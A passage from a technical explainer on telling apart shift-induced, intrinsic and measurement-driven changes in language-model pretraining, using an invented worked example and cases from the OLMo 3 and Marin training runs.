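| One old-data branch | 10,000 steps | 10,000 |
| Three branches and two more stream runs | 10,000 steps each | 50,000 |

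These figures are based on two assumptions: scoring a text takes a third as much compute as training on it, and each LLC estimate uses four chains of 200 steps with 25 texts per step. Attribution may take less compute than the refined LLCs, but it comes after them because it needs a probe that isolates the change, and the LLCs help to choose one. In a model with hundreds of heads, measuring every head could take more compute than the branch, in which case it would make sense to run the branch first.

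**Fixed probes.** The monitoring program computed both curves on a sample of recent text, which it replaced every 4,000 steps. The sample from step 48,000 contained 10 per cent code, and the next one, from step 52,000, contained 40 per cent. To check for measurement change, the researcher scores a checkpoint from each side of the jump on fixed samples of both mixtures:

| Checkpoint | Advantage, old mixture | Advantage, new mixture | LLC, old mixture | LLC, new mixture |
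|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,000 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 60 | 74 |
| 53,000 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 68 | 82 |

The earlier weights already have an advantage of 0.39 and an LLC of 74 on the new mixture. Measurement change therefore accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 rise in the advantage and 14 of the 22-point rise in the LLC. The change in weights accounts for the remaining 0.06 and 8, whichever mixture is used to measure it. If the earlier checkpoint had reached 0.45 and 82 on the new mixture, measurement change would have explained both rises in full, and the diagnosis could have stopped here.

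The closely spaced checkpoints show that the advantage on the old mixture rose between steps 51,400 and 52,600. The rise came after the shift, so the new data could have caused it.

**Refined LLCs.** Two heads in the second layer account for most of the change. Their LLCs rise by 3 and 4, with about the same rise on web text as on code, while the other heads' LLCs change by less than 1. Retraining either head alone lowers the loss by at most 0.01 nats at both checkpoints. With $n\beta=30$, the error in the LLC from not being at a minimum is therefore at most 0.3, too small to explain the rise.

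Over the same steps, the loss on repeated random tokens falls by 0.9 nats, and ablating the two heads reverses most of that fall. The model has therefore developed or strengthened an induction circuit that works on both kinds of text. This looks more like general development than specialisation in code, but the model could have learned a generally useful skill from code.

**Attribution.** Between steps 51,000 and 53,000 the model trains on 1.2 million web texts and 0.8 million code texts. Per million texts, web text lowers the loss on the repeated tokens by 0.25 nats and code by 0.75, which gives

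$$1.2\times0.25+0.8\times0.75=0.30+0.60=0.90 .$$

With the old mixture and the same effect per text, the fall would have been $1.8\times0.25+0.2\times0.75=0.60$. The effect of code was already growing before the shift, so the shift cannot have started that growth. At a constant learning rate, the effect per million texts rose from 0.05 nats at step 45,000 to 0.15 at step 49,900. These figures suggest that the old mixture would have produced the same change, only later.

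The researcher runs one branch, restoring the weights and optimiser state from step 50,000 and training for 10,000 steps with 10 per cent code. The advantage on the old mixture rises by the same 0.06 in the same two heads, but not until about step 56,000. So the stage is intrinsic relative to the old mixture, but its early arrival is shift-induced.

The three-term formula gives different results at different steps. At step 53,000 the branch has not changed yet, so the whole 0.06 counts as shift-induced. By step 58,000 the branch has caught up, and the whole 0.06 counts as intrinsic. Both results are correct for their step, so the verdict has to include timing.

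Suppose that in repeats of both runs, the change occurs at steps 51,800, 52,000 and 52,300 on the stream, and at 55,100, 56,000 and 57,200 on the old data. On average, it occurs about 4,100 steps earlier on the stream, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1,600 to 6,500 steps.

### Changing one result

Suppose instead that all three old-data branches stay at 0.30 until they end at step 60,000, and that every other result is the same. The diagnosis would then change from mixed to a shift-induced stage, at least within 10,000 steps. The prediction from attribution would have been wrong, perhaps because the effect of each text grows only once a model has seen enough code. The probes, LLCs and attribution scores are identical in both versions, so we would need the old-data branches to tell the two apart, however carefully we analyzed the other measurements.

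If the branches had instead changed at steps 51,900, 52,000 and 52,200, the extra code would have had no detectable effect on the timing, even though code received two thirds of the credit in the attribution.

### From results to a verdict

| Fixed probes | Old-data branches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, while a frozen checkpoint shows the whole jump on the new data | Not needed | Measurement change |
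| Move | The same change at the same time, with little variation between repeats | Intrinsic relative to the old data |
| Move | No such change | Shift-induced, within the number of steps tested |
| Flat | A change that the stream run lacks | The shift prevented or delayed a stage |
| Move | The same change, earlier or later | Mixed: an intrinsic stage with shift-induced timing |
| Move | The same kind of change, but smaller or larger | Mixed: the difference in size is shift-induced |
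| Move | The effect of the new data depends on the starting checkpoint | Mixed: an interaction |
| Move | None, or with a different learning-rate schedule | Undetermined |
| Move | Repeats vary so much that both no effect and a large one remain plausible | Undetermined |

The table applies only if the probes cover the skill in question. An undetermined verdict is more useful with a description of the run that would settle it.

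A verdict must also include its reference distribution, the schedule and length of the branches, and the number of repeats. For the invented run, a full statement might be: "The rise in in-context advantage is intrinsic relative to a mixture of 90 per cent web text and 10 per cent code, continued from step 50,000 for 10,000 steps at the same learning rate. The shift to 40 per cent code brought the rise forward by about 4,100 steps (95 per cent interval 1,600 to 6,500, three runs on each side, one starting checkpoint)."

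The interval covers only the variation between runs. Checkpoint spacing makes each date uncertain by up to 100 steps, the choice of probe texts adds a standard error to each score, and the LLCs depend on the sampler settings. These uncertainties are best reported separately. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the runs, helps little here because three runs allow only ten different resamples.

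*Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) is a good example for the rest of the record. It identifies each run of a small Pythia model by separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order. Its supplement includes checksums and hashes of the test texts, so a reader can verify that a new measurement uses the same probe.

### OLMo 3, where several things change at once

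The invented run had a constant learning rate at the shift, but many real runs do not. Real runs also tend to lack documentation. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited 41 model releases and found that only three adequately documented the mix of subject areas in their training data. None of the 27 releases it classed as only open-weight met its standard for replicable data. One exception is *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which comes with its training datasets and major intermediate checkpoints.

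Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe another, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. They released the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. The 7-billion-weight model first trained on 5.93 trillion tokens of a broad mixture, then on 100 billion tokens of a more specialised one, a phase they call midtraining. At the boundary, much more changed than the data:

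| | End of pretraining | Start of midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.000207 |
| Tokens per step | 4.2 million | 2.1 million |
| General web pages | 76% | 27% |
| Code | 7% | 20% |
| Synthetic mathematics | None | 19% |
| Instructions and reasoning traces | None | 14% |

The learning rate rose almost sevenfold without a warm-up and then fell linearly to zero. Suppose a researcher finds a jump in in-context learning 2,000 steps after this boundary.

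The released material is enough to test for measurement change, since anyone can score the available checkpoints on fixed texts from both mixtures and compute their refined LLCs. Attribution by source is also possible, but attribution by date is harder because the published mixtures are reconstructions. They contain every token from the actual run, but this doesn't establish the order in which the model saw them.

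Ettinger and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they skewed the 100-billion-token midtraining mixture. The model midtrained without mathematics, code or reasoning data scored 27.5 on mathematics tests, and the one midtrained without question-answering or instruction data scored 60.8. By comparison, two midtraining runs of the larger model with different seeds differed by only 1.3 points on such tests. If the skewed runs shared a schedule, as seems likely, the data must explain most of the gap between them. But neither run continued on the old mixture, so they cannot show what would have happened without the shift.

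The closest thing to an old-data branch is a set of short trial runs on web text alone, which served as baselines for new datasets. In one comparison over 5 billion tokens, the web-only run scored 7.9 on a programming test and the run with added reasoning data scored 19.5. Another web-only baseline, twice as long, scored 16.0 on the same test, so a fair comparison needs runs of the same length from the same checkpoint. These baselines are only a rough guide to the old mixture, because about a quarter of it was not general web text.

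### The missing run and its cost

The missing run would start from the last pretraining checkpoint and use midtraining's learning rates and batch size, but keep the old data mixture. Comparing it with the actual midtraining run would isolate the effect of the data. Measuring the effect of the schedule too would require a second branch on the old mixture, with the old batch size and the learning rate held at 0.00003.

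At the reported speed of 8,500 tokens per second on each processor, the first branch would take about 3,300 processor-hours for all 100 billion tokens, or roughly \$6,500 at the \$2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. The first 10,000 steps would cost about \$1,400 and cover the jump in this example. If the checkpoint lacks its optimiser state, the researcher would also have to repeat the actual midtraining run from the same weights, which would double the cost.

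The choice of text is less clear. The smaller model had already trained on its whole pretraining mixture once, so a branch on that mixture would repeat text. Ettinger and colleagues also have a larger pool with unused web pages, but these are worse on average, because the selection favoured high-quality pages and repeated the best of them up to seven times. The larger model is a better candidate because its pretraining stopped after 5.5 of the planned 5.93 trillion tokens, which leaves about 430 billion tokens of the mixture unused. A researcher would need the batch order to find them, and a full branch would cost about \$28,000.

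*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar set of runs on a much smaller scale. Its image classifiers switch between two datasets of small images at a constant learning rate, with three seeds. Further runs stay on the same data, change only the learning rate, or train from scratch. Together, these runs could separate the effects that coincide at OLMo 3's boundary.

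### Two changes that Marin could explain

Marin's logs contain two changes that the developers could explain without an old-data branch. The first occurred near step 190,000 in the training of its 32-billion-weight model, during a cooldown, a final phase in which the learning rate falls. The training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, although the mixture had not changed. The losses on fixed validation texts did not shift, so the developers concluded that the incoming text had changed rather than the model.

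The developers blamed the shuffle, which chose the text at position $x$ by the rule $(ax+b) \bmod N$, where $N$ is the number of texts. If $a$ is 3 and $N$ is a million, the first 333,000 or so positions hold every third text from the whole collection, in its original order. Similar texts then arrive together, even though every text appears exactly once and the proportions of the sources stay the same.

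Marin restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and the same optimiser schedule, and the shift did not return. The score on a programming test also rose from 29 to 43. The schedule cannot explain that gain, but the new shuffle may have contributed little to it, because Marin had also replaced the mathematics data and added Python code.

The second change came at step 200,000 of the 8-billion-weight model's training. Up to then, the learning rate had fallen for 1,000 steps in every 10,000. Marin switched to 2,000 steps in every 20,000. The loss fell on texts that resembled the training data but rose markedly on some others, including posts from Reddit and Twitter. Only the schedule had changed, although the result looks like specialisation after a data shift. Some of the test texts ended in a space, unlike the training data, and the longer decay had made the model better at predicting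 that no space would follow, which raised the loss on those texts.

A later transition in the same run is harder to explain because Marin raised the learning rate tenfold and moved to a new web collection over the same 2,000 steps. In *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation*, the developers acknowledge that their earlier cooldown experiments had not carefully controlled for changing the mixture partway through a run. They propose a comparison in which one cooldown keeps the original mixture. Marin's *Experiment 950* instead tests different learning-rate schedules by training three models with 1.4 billion weights on the same data.
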